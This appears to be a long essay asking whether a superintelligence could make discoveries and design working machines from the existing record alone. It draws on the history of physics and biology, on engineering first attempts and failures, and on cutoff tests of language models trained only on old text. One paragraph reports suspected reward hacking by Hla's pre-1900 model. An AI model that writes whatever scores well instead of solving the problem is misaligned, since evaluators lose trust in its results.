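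Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that starlight bends as general relativity predicts, and the theory proved precise enough for engineering. In 1977, the United States tested an atomic clock in orbit for what became GPS. Engineers still launched it with the relativity correction switched off to test the theory, and the clock ran fast by an amount within 1 per cent of the prediction.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

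Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that passed some selection. The predictions that become famous are the ones that experiments confirm. Ten celebrated successes could have come from twelve bold predictions or twelve thousand, so we can't infer how often such predictions are right from the successes alone.

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, which treats three of the fundamental forces as aspects of one. Unifying two of them had already worked very well. The new theory implied that protons decay after roughly 10<sup>31</sup> years on average, so about a hundred should decay each year in a few thousand tonnes of water, which contain about 10<sup>33</sup> protons. Detectors of that size recorded none in the 1980s, and physicists now know that the type of decay that should be most common under the theory takes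 more than 10<sup>34</sup> years on average, if it happens at all.

Many physicists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find superpartners, heavier counterparts of the known particles that would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2015 that there was still no sign of them, and later searches have not found any either, though they might still exist at higher masses. Einstein spent his last three decades looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism without success, although *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) calls the approach that led him to general relativity "uniquely successful".

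Calculating a success rate requires a complete list of predictions, like Scerri's for Mendeleev, and such lists are rare. Famous examples can also make theory look less reliable than it is, because they leave out the millions of correct predictions that engineers derive from well-tested equations, such as how far a beam will bend. A superintelligence designing a machine would need many predictions of that kind, and possibly only a few like Dirac's.

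### Evidence that nobody had used

Weber and Gustav Kirchhoff both noticed before Maxwell that Weber's electrical measurement was close to the speed of light. Neither took it as a hint that light is electrical, according to *The c equivalence principle and the correct form of writing Maxwell's equations* (2010). Jérôme Lalande recorded Neptune twice in May 1795, 51 years before its discovery, but marked the observations as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot saw tracks that curved like a positive particle's but dismissed them as experimental errors.

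In *Missed Opportunities* (1972), the physicist Freeman Dyson argues that nineteenth-century mathematicians could have discovered the central idea of special relativity, that moving observers disagree about the time, by studying Maxwell's equations as carefully as their predecessors had studied Newton's. Newton's equations keep the same form for observers moving at different steady speeds if the observers agree on the time, but Maxwell's do so only if they disagree. Einstein published the theory 40 years after Maxwell's 1865 paper.

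Dyson adds that a bold mathematician could have predicted the expansion of the universe in 1908 by taking the same reasoning about symmetry one step further. That would have been closer to a lucky guess. He mentions a later proof that eight such symmetries are possible under reasonable assumptions, so picking the right one would still have taken about three bits of evidence.

Independent discoveries are another sign that the evidence was sufficient, since several people are unlikely to make the same lucky guess. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries in 1922. Three groups published the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and two Soviet students, Alexander Migdal and Alexander Polyakov, worked out a version the next year without knowing about those papers. John Couch Adams also calculated a position for Neptune, although his predictions varied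 by some 20 degrees. But near-simultaneous discoveries also suggest that people often use evidence soon after it becomes sufficient, which would leave less for a superintelligence to find. The 40 years between Maxwell's equations and Einstein's special relativity are better evidence that discoveries can remain unmade long after the evidence for them is available.

There is probably a backlog of discoveries waiting to be inferred today as well. Dyson blamed missed discoveries on mathematicians and physicists not talking to each other, and science has since become far more specialised. A system that had read everything would not have that problem. Fundamental physics may offer it fewer discoveries than other fields, because existing theories already fit almost every measurement there.

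It is harder to know which new predictions to trust without testing them. Suppose a design works only if ten new predictions are all correct, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. If each has Mendeleev's success rate of 8 in 15, the design will work about once in 540 attempts. If each is 99 per cent reliable, it will work about 90 per cent of the time.

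## Discoveries that existing theory did not anticipate

Theorists predicted Neptune and the positron, but X-rays, radioactivity and the muon took nearly everyone by surprise. Human failure to predict a discovery is only weak evidence that a greater intelligence could not have predicted it. Suppose scientists miss 95 per cent of the discoveries that could be predicted from the existing record, and all of those that could not. Then the fact that they missed a particular discovery favours its having been unpredictable by a likelihood ratio of only 100 to 95, or about 0.07 bits.

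A more informative test is whether anyone can, after the discovery, derive it from the earlier record alone. The answer depends largely on why theory missed it. Some surprises followed from laws that physicists already knew, though nobody had done the calculation. Others depended on facts that no known law determined. In biology, many surprises are mechanisms that exist only because of accidents of evolution.

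### Consequences nobody had worked out

In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing studied a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field, close to absolute zero. The layer's Hall resistance, which is the sideways voltage divided by the current, had flat steps at the values

$$R = \frac{h}{\nu e^2}$$

where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and ν is a whole number. Two years later Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard found a step at ν = 1/3, as if something in the layer carried a third of an electron's charge. This is the fractional quantum Hall effect, and nobody had predicted it. Yet physicists had known the equation for electrons that repel each other in a magnetic field since the 1920s. Robert Laughlin explained the effect in 1983 by guessing a solution to that equation, and he checked his guess against exact calculations for a few electrons. An ideal reasoner could have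 done the same in 1930. A physical one would first have had to think of asking about a flat sheet of electrons, which nobody could make at the time.

Superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a certain temperature, offer a more practical example. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how vibrating atoms can bind electrons into pairs. Canfield and Crabtree (2003), in *Magnesium Diboride*, give their formula for the transition temperature T<sub>c</sub>:

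$$k_B T_c = 1.13\,\hbar\omega_D\,e^{-1/VN(E_F)}$$

Here ω<sub>D</sub> is a typical frequency of the vibrations, V is the strength of the attraction between electrons, and N(E<sub>F</sub>) is the number of electron states available for pairing. The other symbols are constants of nature. Light atoms vibrate quickly, so boron compounds looked promising, and physicists tested several (Fisher, Bouquet and colleagues, *Identification and Characterization of Two Energy Gaps in Superconducting MgB2*). But between 1950 and 1980 the record for compounds of this general kind rose only to just over 23 kelvin, according to Canfield and Crabtree.

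In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan announced that magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 kelvin. Chemists had studied the compound since the 1950s, and suppliers sold it for less than $2 a gram, as Physics Today (2001) reported. In 1957 two chemists had measured its heat capacity down to temperatures below the superconducting transition and reported nothing unusual.

Having the right theory was not enough, because the transition temperature given by the formula is very sensitive to VN(E<sub>F</sub>). If the vibration energy corresponds to 900 kelvin, the transition temperature is about 7 kelvin when VN(E<sub>F</sub>) is 0.2 and about 36 kelvin when it is 0.3. A theorist with a slightly wrong estimate would have dismissed magnesium diboride. Average properties were misleading too, because one distortion of the boron layers contributes far more to the superconductivity than all the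 other vibrations, as Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* explains. But once theorists knew that the compound was a superconductor, they explained the result within months using existing theory. In 2014 other theorists calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct near 200 kelvin under extreme pressure, and a German laboratory soon measured 203 kelvin. A superintelligence that could have done such calculations for every compound in the chemical catalogues of 1990 would probably have found magnesium diboride.

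The cuprates, which are ceramics containing copper and oxygen, are a less encouraging case. McKelvey, in *Understanding Superconductivity*, recalls an expert who doubted that anyone would see superconductivity at 40 kelvin in their lifetimes. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found it at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen, and within a year other cuprates had passed 90 kelvin. French chemists had published a similar ceramic in 1985 and reported that it conducts like a metal, but they had not cooled it below about −100 °C. The known laws of electrons and nuclei presumably imply that cuprates superconduct. Anyone with the ceramic and some liquid helium could confirm in a day that they do, but physicists still disagreed about the mechanism decades after the discovery.

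### Facts that no known law determined

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, when a screen near his covered discharge tube began to glow. Maxwell's equations allow electromagnetic waves as short as X-rays, but physicists had not yet identified the electron, so they could not have calculated that electrons striking the tube would produce such waves. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings had accidentally made an X-ray photograph in Philadelphia in 1890, but they could not explain it and put it away, so a reader of the public record would not have seen it.

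The clue to radioactivity, in contrast, was already in print when Henri Becquerel found in 1896 that uranium salts darken a wrapped photographic plate without sunlight. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had reported in the late 1850s that uranium salts affect photographic paper in the dark. A careful reader could have suspected an unknown radiation almost 40 years before Becquerel. However, that reader could not have inferred from what was then known about atoms how much energy they contain, or that thorium is radioactive and iron is not.

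No clue in existing theory or data pointed to the muon, which Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found in cosmic rays in 1936. It resembles an electron but is about 207 times heavier. Physicists took it for a particle that Hideki Yukawa had predicted to explain what holds atomic nuclei together, until experiments in the 1940s showed that it hardly interacts with nuclei. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Even with the Standard Model, physicists have to measure the muon's mass because the theory does not predict it. The muon's existence changes the electron's magnetism by only about three parts in a trillion, and physicists did not come close to that precision until the late 1980s. The data of 1935 therefore fitted a world with or without muons equally well, and more intelligence would not have helped anyone tell which was real.

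Some evidence for the accelerating expansion of the universe existed before it was measured. In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars were about 20 per cent fainter than they would have been if the expansion were not speeding up. Einstein's equations allow a constant, Λ, that can make the expansion accelerate, but they don't determine its value, which could be zero. Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt had already argued in 1995 that Λ was probably not zero, based on existing evidence that included the ages of the oldest stars and the amount of matter in the universe. A better reasoner might have been fairly confident of the acceleration before 1998, though much less confident than after the new measurements.

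### Inventions of evolution

Chemistry allows far more molecular mechanisms than evolution has produced. Working out which ones exist would require knowing the history of life as well as the laws of physics, so even an ideal reasoner would need observations of living things. But those observations may suggest a mechanism before anyone isolates it.

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, and independently David Baltimore, found that certain tumour viruses, which store their genes as RNA, contain an enzyme called reverse transcriptase that copies RNA into DNA. Temin had argued since 1964 that these viruses must make a DNA copy of themselves, because a drug that stops cells copying DNA into RNA also stopped the viruses multiplying. He had drawn the right conclusion from laboratory results that most biologists discounted.

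Researchers also saw signs of RNA interference before anyone had explained it. In 1990 plant biologists gave purple petunias an extra copy of a pigment gene, and many of the flowers turned white. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues reported silencing a worm gene with RNA that should have had no effect on it. Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues showed in 1998 that double-stranded RNA was responsible. They injected each strand separately and then both together, and the two together silenced the gene far more effectively. Somebody who had read all the earlier papers might have suspected a shared mechanism, but those papers did not show that double-stranded RNA caused the silencing.

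In the early 1990s, the endocrinologist John Eng found a peptide called exendin-4 in the venom of the Gila monster, a North American lizard. It acts like the human hormone GLP-1, which makes the pancreas release insulin. GLP-1 disappears from the blood within minutes, while exendin-4 lasts for hours. Exendin-4 became the diabetes drug exenatide in 2005. According to *Randomness, reconstructed*, the weight-loss drugs that followed drew on four separate research programmes over five decades, none aimed at weight loss.

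Nobody could have deduced from first principles that a lizard makes such a peptide. But chemists later made long-lasting drugs, including semaglutide (Ozempic), by modifying the human hormone so that enzymes break it down more slowly and it binds to a protein in the blood. A designer who needs a molecule with a certain effect can sometimes make one without predicting which one evolution has already made.

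### How databases explained the CRISPR repeats

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues were sequencing a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they found an odd stretch of DNA next to it. It had 14 copies of a 29-letter sequence, separated by "spacers" of 32 or 33 letters that were all different (Sorek, Kunin and Hugenholtz, *CRISPR*, 2007). In 1992 Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and at first took them for a sequencing error. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera write in *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria* that very little sequence data was public until 1995, when researchers published the first complete genome of a free-living organism.

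Mojica thought the repeats helped divide DNA between daughter cells, and other biologists suggested they were mobile elements or part of a DNA repair system. Meanwhile, Mojica's group kept comparing new spacers with the public databases and found no matches until the early 2000s, when a spacer from a newly sequenced strain of *E. coli* matched a virus that infects the same species.

Mojica's group then compared about 4,500 spacers from 67 strains with the databases, and 88 matched known sequences. Of these, 47 matched viruses, 10 matched plasmids (small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria) and 31 matched chromosomes, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. Published studies showed that viruses and plasmids with a matching sequence often failed to infect the strain that carried the spacer, although they spread well in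 closely related strains without it. From the matches and these studies, the group inferred that the spacers were a memory of past infections and that CRISPR was therefore an immune system.

A single good match was strong evidence of where a spacer came from. There are about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible 32-letter sequences, and the databases of the time held about 30 billion letters, so an unrelated spacer would match exactly by chance less than once in a hundred million searches. Approximate matches by chance are more likely.

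Ishino's 14 repeats enclosed 13 spacers, probably too few to find such a match even with the databases of the early 2000s. If each spacer had a 2 per cent chance of matching something, as in Mojica's survey, the chance of at least one match was only about 23 per cent. Matches were rare because biologists had sequenced so few viruses. They had sequenced more than a dozen that infect *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt, and about 40 per cent of its spacers matched something. At that rate, 13 spacers would almost certainly have produced a match. So the repeats had been in the record since 1987, but most of the viral sequences needed to explain them were added later. CRISPR is therefore a weaker example of an overlooked discovery than the 25 years between the first repeats and gene editing suggest.

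Once the evidence existed, people used it fairly quickly. Mojica's group submitted its paper in 2003, but four journals rejected it, and it did not appear until 2005. Two other groups published similar findings that year. One of them, led by Alexander Bolotin, also predicted from the genome that a large protein near the repeats, now known as Cas9, could cut DNA or RNA (Flagship Pioneering, *A History of CRISPR*).

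Laboratory work still added a great deal. Mojica's tests of the immunity idea in *E. coli* gave erratic results, and biologists learned only later that the bacterium's CRISPR system is usually switched off. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues exposed *S. thermophilus* to two viruses and recovered nine resistant mutants. Each had added one to four new spacers copied from the virus it had encountered. Inserting such spacers into a vulnerable strain made it resistant, and deleting them made it vulnerable again.

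Sorek and colleagues still described the mechanism that year as a matter of educated guesses from sequence data. The leading guess was that CRISPR destroyed the RNA copies of viral genes. Experiments in 2008 and 2010 showed that the systems under study target the DNA itself, which makes gene editing possible. In 2011 biologists discovered that Cas9 also needs a second small RNA. Part of that RNA pairs with the repeats, and its gene was already in the published genome, so a sharper reader might have spotted it. But that reader would still have had several plausible mechanisms to choose from.

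### Measuring how often discoveries are unexpected

The idea that research on one problem often solves another has long influenced how governments fund science, but Sampat and Yaqub treat it as "a hypothesis, not a fact". Testing it requires a definition of serendipity. Yaqub (2016) started from the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton and distinguished four types. Researchers may look for one thing and solve a different problem, or solve the intended problem by an unexpected route. They may also explore without a target and make a discovery that solves an existing problem, or one that becomes useful only later. Only some of these types involve a fact that theory failed to predict.

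Estimates of how often serendipity contributes to research vary with the definition and with whom researchers ask. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, cite a study in which 8.3 per cent of scientists' accounts of their own highly cited papers credited serendipity. A survey of more than 3,000 researchers gave 17 per cent, and other reports reach 33 per cent. Ross and colleagues also warn of a publication bias, since people tend to call an accident serendipity only if it leads to a discovery.

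The largest count measures how often papers fall outside the research categories of the grants that funded them, not how often theory failed to anticipate a discovery. For *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues trained a program to sort papers into the categories that the US National Institutes of Health uses for its grants. They applied it to about 1.25 million pairs of grants and resulting papers, from 90,962 grants. In 70 per cent of pairs, the paper belonged to at least one category that the grant did not. That figure fell to 58 per cent when they merged similar categories, and the paper and grant shared no category in only 13 per cent of pairs. By this definition, a paper from a cancer grant is "unexpected" if it also concerns diabetes, even if the researchers expected it to. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

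In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss examined more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize. About one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity. Krauss argues that these moments usually came soon after somebody first used a powerful new tool, such as Röntgen's discharge tube, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made these discoveries too.

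None of these studies checked whether someone could have inferred the discovery from earlier publications, so none measures how often a superintelligence without a laboratory would fail to infer one. Krauss's result is the most relevant, because a new tool often produces a kind of observation that the record did not contain before. But a discovery that required a tool may still have been predictable. Akimitsu's group needed a cryostat to discover that magnesium diboride superconducts, although they could have predicted this with a good enough calculation.

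## How untested designs fared at first use

A calculation would have had to get only one property of one compound right to find magnesium diboride in a catalogue. The designer of a machine must get many such properties right, and also how the parts affect each other, for the machine to work. Engineers have sometimes had to run a large design for the first time without a full test, because testing was impossible or too expensive. These first attempts are the closest historical parallel to building something designed by a system without a laboratory.

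### First attempts that worked

Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. A chain reaction sustains itself if each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next, and nobody had seen that happen. But the group had built a series of smaller piles and could calculate how a larger one would behave from the way neutrons thinned out inside them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that the group had measured each of the reactor's three main arrangements of uranium and graphite separately. The best multiplied neutrons by 1.07 per generation, ignoring those that would escape. The reactor sustained a chain reaction before the builders had finished the planned sphere, and they ran it at about half a watt.

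The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, killing tens of thousands of people, had never had a full-scale test. Its gun-type design was the simpler of the two American designs, and physicists had measured the most important quantities beforehand. The laboratory that designed both did not trust calculations and partial tests alone for the more complicated one, so it ran a full-scale test in New Mexico first.

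The Saturn V Moon rocket first flew in November 1967. NASA had planned to test it one stage at a time, but launched it with all three stages live, and the flight was a success. Engineers had already fired the stages on the ground, and the third stage had flown on a smaller rocket. They had also run about 2,000 full-scale firings to stop combustion in the main engines from becoming unstable, a problem they could not solve with the theory of the time. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage would not restart. One cause was a fuel line that broke. It had passed its ground tests because air liquefied on the cold metal and damped its vibrations, but at high altitude there was too little air for this to happen.

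The first Space Shuttle flight, in April 1981, carried two astronauts. During re-entry, the shuttle's nose pitched up more than engineers had predicted from wind-tunnel tests, largely because the tunnels could not reproduce air that hot and fast. A flap at the back had to move about twice as far as planned to compensate, and luckily it could. NASA later estimated that each of the early shuttle flights had about a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, so the first flight's success is weak evidence that the design was safe.

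The Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, lowered on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. NASA could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. Engineers instead tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on aircraft and simulated the landing many times. They first chose a heat-shield material that had worked on earlier Mars landers. They replaced it after it failed in tests that imitated Curiosity's faster and hotter entry. A designer who relied only on the record of successful landings might have kept the original material.

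### What the designers of the failures lacked

DuPont designed the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, for 250 megawatts, about 500 million times the power of Fermi's first run. In September 1944 its chain reaction died out within hours of starting because xenon-135, an atom left over when uranium splits, was absorbing the neutrons. John Wheeler, a physicist on the project, had worried beforehand that a leftover atom might do this. His colleague Dale Babcock recalls the figures in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, using barns, a unit for how readily an atom absorbs neutrons. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate a leftover atom of up to about 150,000 barns. The highest value then known was about 50,000, but xenon-135 turned out to have a value of about 3.5 million.

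No one could have worked out by reasoning alone how strongly xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons. It absorbs them so well because the nucleus plus an extra neutron has an energy within about a tenth of an electronvolt of an excited state. The neutron's binding energy is about eight million electronvolts, so a theorist would need to calculate it to roughly one part in 100 million, which is still not possible with nuclear theory.

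The reactor eventually worked because DuPont had built it with more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations required. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalls that the calculations called for about 1,500 channels, and that DuPont added a third more, following normal practice in chemical engineering. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists had complained that this was too cautious. The reactor finally ran steadily with about 1,950 of its 2,004 channels loaded.

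The National Ignition Facility in California had better theory and far better computers. It fires 192 laser beams at a metal cylinder to crush a capsule of hydrogen a few millimetres wide. In 2009, its managers promised that by September 2012 it would reach ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers. Science News' *Ignition Failed* describes simulations with more than a million lines of code, based partly on measurements from hundreds of nuclear explosions. Many of them predicted that the facility would reach ignition comfortably. But its laser was dozens of times more energetic than any before it, and simulations had also wrongly predicted ignition for the laboratory's previous large laser, Nova.

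The laser worked well, but the capsules did not behave as predicted. Crandall (2012) reported in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* that a combined measure of performance had reached only 10 per cent of its target. Material from the capsule's shell began to contaminate the fuel at implosion speeds above 300 kilometres per second, but the design needed 370. To match the experiments, modellers had to adjust the simulated radiation reaching the capsule by up to 60 per cent, without knowing why. If Carroll is right, the fundamental laws involved were already known, so the predictions failed because of the approximations needed to apply those laws.

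Ignition came in December 2022, after a decade of experiments, better capsules and a more energetic laser. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* reports that a week earlier, a model fitted to previous shots had given the design about a 50 per cent chance of success, the first prediction of its kind. The same design can still give different results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) describes an improved design that released 5 megajoules on one attempt and 8.6 on another. The second attempt released more mainly because the target was better made and the laser delivered its energy more accurately.

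The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 yielded about 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6 because they wrongly assumed that one nuclear reaction would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A device can therefore work on the first attempt and still have dangerous effects that its designers did not predict.

Other failures involved effects that somebody already understood. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940 in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had calculated that it could withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind. But the deck was so thin and flexible that it began to twist, and each twist let the wind add energy to the next. Aircraft engineers already knew this effect from wings, and wind had shaken apart several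 nineteenth-century suspension bridges. A system that had read about both could have recognised the danger.

A superintelligence with the software and the flight plan could probably have prevented the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket's guidance software, taken from Ariane 4, failed when storing a number related to horizontal speed in a format too small for it. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The backup unit ran the same software and also failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) says that engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they thought these were physically limited or had a "large margin of safety". The board concluded that a ground test using simulated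 flight data would have exposed the fault.

Success depended more on whether the tests covered the conditions of actual use than on how much testing was done. Ariane's guidance unit had passed rigorous tests, but none of them simulated an Ariane 5 flight. Fermi's group had measured the same arrangements it later used, at similarly low power, while Hanford's designers had to rely on measurements made at almost no power for a reactor that would run at 250 megawatts. The shuttle also met conditions that its wind tunnels had not reproduced, but its flap could compensate for the resulting error.

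### How often rockets and chips work first time

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often first attempts succeed, but rockets provide better statistics. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists new rockets since 2010 and counts 18 failures in 40 first flights, or 45 per cent, and 7 in 26 second flights. The count is strict. Its failures include the first Ariane 6, which reached orbit and released satellites before its upper stage malfunctioned, and Rocket Lab's first Electron, which was flying normally when safety officers destroyed it because of a fault in ground equipment. An older count in The Space Review, covering the first orbital attempt of each rocket family since Sputnik, found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures.

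Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found only 15 failures, about 10 per cent, in 151 early flights of American rockets from 1980 to 2017. They counted first and second flights, and included existing models with a major change, such as a new upper stage. They left out developers with fewer than five successful launches. Even for these experienced developers, the usual risk analyses had underestimated the risk of early flights, because they assumed that previous flights had already exposed the rocket's faults. The omitted causes of failure included design errors, but also poor quality control and incorrect installation, which a perfect design would not prevent.

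Experience probably explains much of the gap between the two failure rates. In Slingshot's list, all five new rockets in China's state-built Long March series succeeded on their first flights, while the first orbital rockets from seven young Western companies (Rocket Lab, Astra, Firefly, Virgin Orbit, ABL, Relativity Space and Isar) all failed. The newcomers could read the published literature on rocketry, but they had less money, fewer earlier designs to build on, and perhaps less of the unwritten skill that researchers have also described in weapons laboratories.

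Chips have a much lower success rate, although engineers simulate them extensively before manufacture. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. According to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, the rate was between 30 and 33 per cent from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when it was 26 per cent. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable.

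Siemens sells software for checking chip designs, so it has an interest in the subject. It wrote the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 survey, which Wilson Research Group, a market research firm, carried out (Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024)). The 2026 sample included 320 people on custom-chip projects, many of them working on processors and AI accelerators (Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026)). The percentages are based on people's reports about their projects, not a count of all new chips. A chip that needs a second version may have only one faulty feature.

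Errors in the logic are still a major reason for making another version of a chip, and designers know exactly the rules that logic follows, so unknown physics is not the main problem. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can also fail when every block is correct, because some interactions appear only when hardware and software run together under real conditions. A superintelligence should be able to find many more of these errors before manufacture, so the 5 per cent figure reflects human limits more than missing data.

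### Margins as a substitute for tests

Optimists can reply that a superintelligence would not need precise predictions, because it could choose designs that work even if its calculations are far off. K. Eric Drexler relied on conservative margins in his designs for molecular machines, and civil engineers routinely do the same. Most new buildings stand up even though no one built and tested a full-size copy first.

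A simple calculation shows how much margins can help. Suppose a machine has 100 requirements, and the calculation behind each is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a design with a safety factor m meets one requirement with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln m}{\ln 1.5}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than x standard deviations above average. With a safety factor of 2, each requirement has about a 96 per cent chance of being met, but the chance that all 100 are met is only about 1 per cent if the errors are independent. A factor of 3 raises it to about 71 per cent, and a factor of 4 to about 97 per cent.

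Some goals leave little room for wide margins under any known design. A rocket with every part four times as strong would probably be too heavy to reach orbit, and the National Ignition Facility could not simply quadruple its laser's energy. A superintelligence might find a less demanding design that does the same job, and the first version of a dangerous technology might not need to perform very well.

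Sceptics also object that nobody can allow a margin for an effect they have not thought of. The Tacoma Narrows collapse supports this objection, because the bridge's strength against a steady wind did not stop it from twisting. Hanford is a partial counterexample. Every neutron absorber uses up the same surplus of neutrons, so extra fuel could compensate for xenon-135 even though DuPont's engineers had not known about it. A general margin can cover an unknown effect if the effect draws on a quantity that the design has in surplus.

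The designer cannot calculate how large such a margin has to be. The Hanford reactor needed about 450 of its 504 extra channels. If DuPont had added a quarter to the physicists' figure instead of a third, the reactor would have had 1,875 channels, about 75 too few.

A designer can also reduce the risk from unknown effects by staying close to conditions already measured, though this rules out some of the most radical technologies. Another option is to build a machine that its operators can start slowly and adjust. Fermi's group withdrew the last control rod in steps and measured the neutrons after each step, and Hanford's operators had time to identify the poison and add fuel. By contrast, Ariane 5's guidance failed 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, too soon for anyone to correct it. But starting slowly and adjusting is itself a form of experiment, because the operators can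 observe what the machine does.

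## Tests of AI models on discoveries made after their training data ends

In a cutoff test, researchers train an AI model only on text from before a certain date, then check whether it can infer discoveries that people made later. Ordinary language models are useless for this because their training data includes those discoveries. Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* raises a similar problem with claims that today's models have found something new. Outsiders can't search the models' training data, so they can't check whether the answer was already there.

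### The Einstein test

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, credit Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with the best-known version of the idea, now called the Einstein test. It tests whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. In the test's most detailed form, experts pick a historical breakthrough, gather everything known before it, and tell the system which problem to solve without hinting at the solution. Human assistants then supply the results of any experiment the system asks for, if people could have done it at the time. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

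Because assistants run experiments that the system requests, this is a test of scientific ability in general. A system that passed after requesting ten experiments would show that it can choose experiments well, but not that the earlier data and literature were enough to make the discovery. To learn what a superintelligence could do without a laboratory, the examiners would have to refuse all such requests.

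The difficulty of the test also depends heavily on the cutoff date. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he calculated that starlight should bend near the Sun. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read both papers. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein four more years, but it would already have the central idea. A 1904 cutoff would be a much harder test of whether a model can come up with such ideas itself.

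### Models that have read only old text

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026) is the most direct test so far. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. He then tested it on the discoveries that led to quantum theory and relativity. Its answers occasionally came close to the right idea, but the prompts already contained the key observations or thought experiments. A prompt about a man in a closed lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration contains most of what Einstein realised in 1907. Hla also suspected reward hacking, in which a model learns to write whatever earns a high score instead of solving the problem.

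Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They want to know whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. The two examples would test different abilities, because Turing needed no measurements, while a helicopter designer has to know how rotors behave in air.

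Levine and colleagues have reported more modest results. They showed talkie a few examples of Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after its cutoff, and asked it to write new programs. It sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a program that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the program that shifts them back. The model had applied the idea of an inverse to something absent from its training text, though this is a long way from a scientific discovery.

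Some later information had also leaked into the training text. An early version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks come from modern documents with the wrong date, or from new introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out such documents, but it missed some.

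Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure this leakage. They built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, and tested it and several other historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The leaks seemed tiny. On the strict standard, which required the correct year, the worst result was 0.1 per cent of the events after the cutoff, or about one event. On a looser standard, talkie had leaks for about nine events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the dates in library catalogues. A catalogue may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as one from the 1890s.

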